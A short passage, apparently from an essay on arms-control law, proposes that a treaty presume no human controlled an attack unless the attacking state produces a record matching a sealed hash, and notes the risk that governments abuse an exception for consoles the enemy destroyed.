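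A treaty could deal with this by shifting the burden of proof to the attacking state. If the state could not produce a record that matched the sealed hash, a tribunal could presume that no person had controlled the attack. That would give governments a strong reason to keep and produce the records. The rule would need an exception for consoles that the enemy had destroyed, and a dishonest government could try to abuse that exception.
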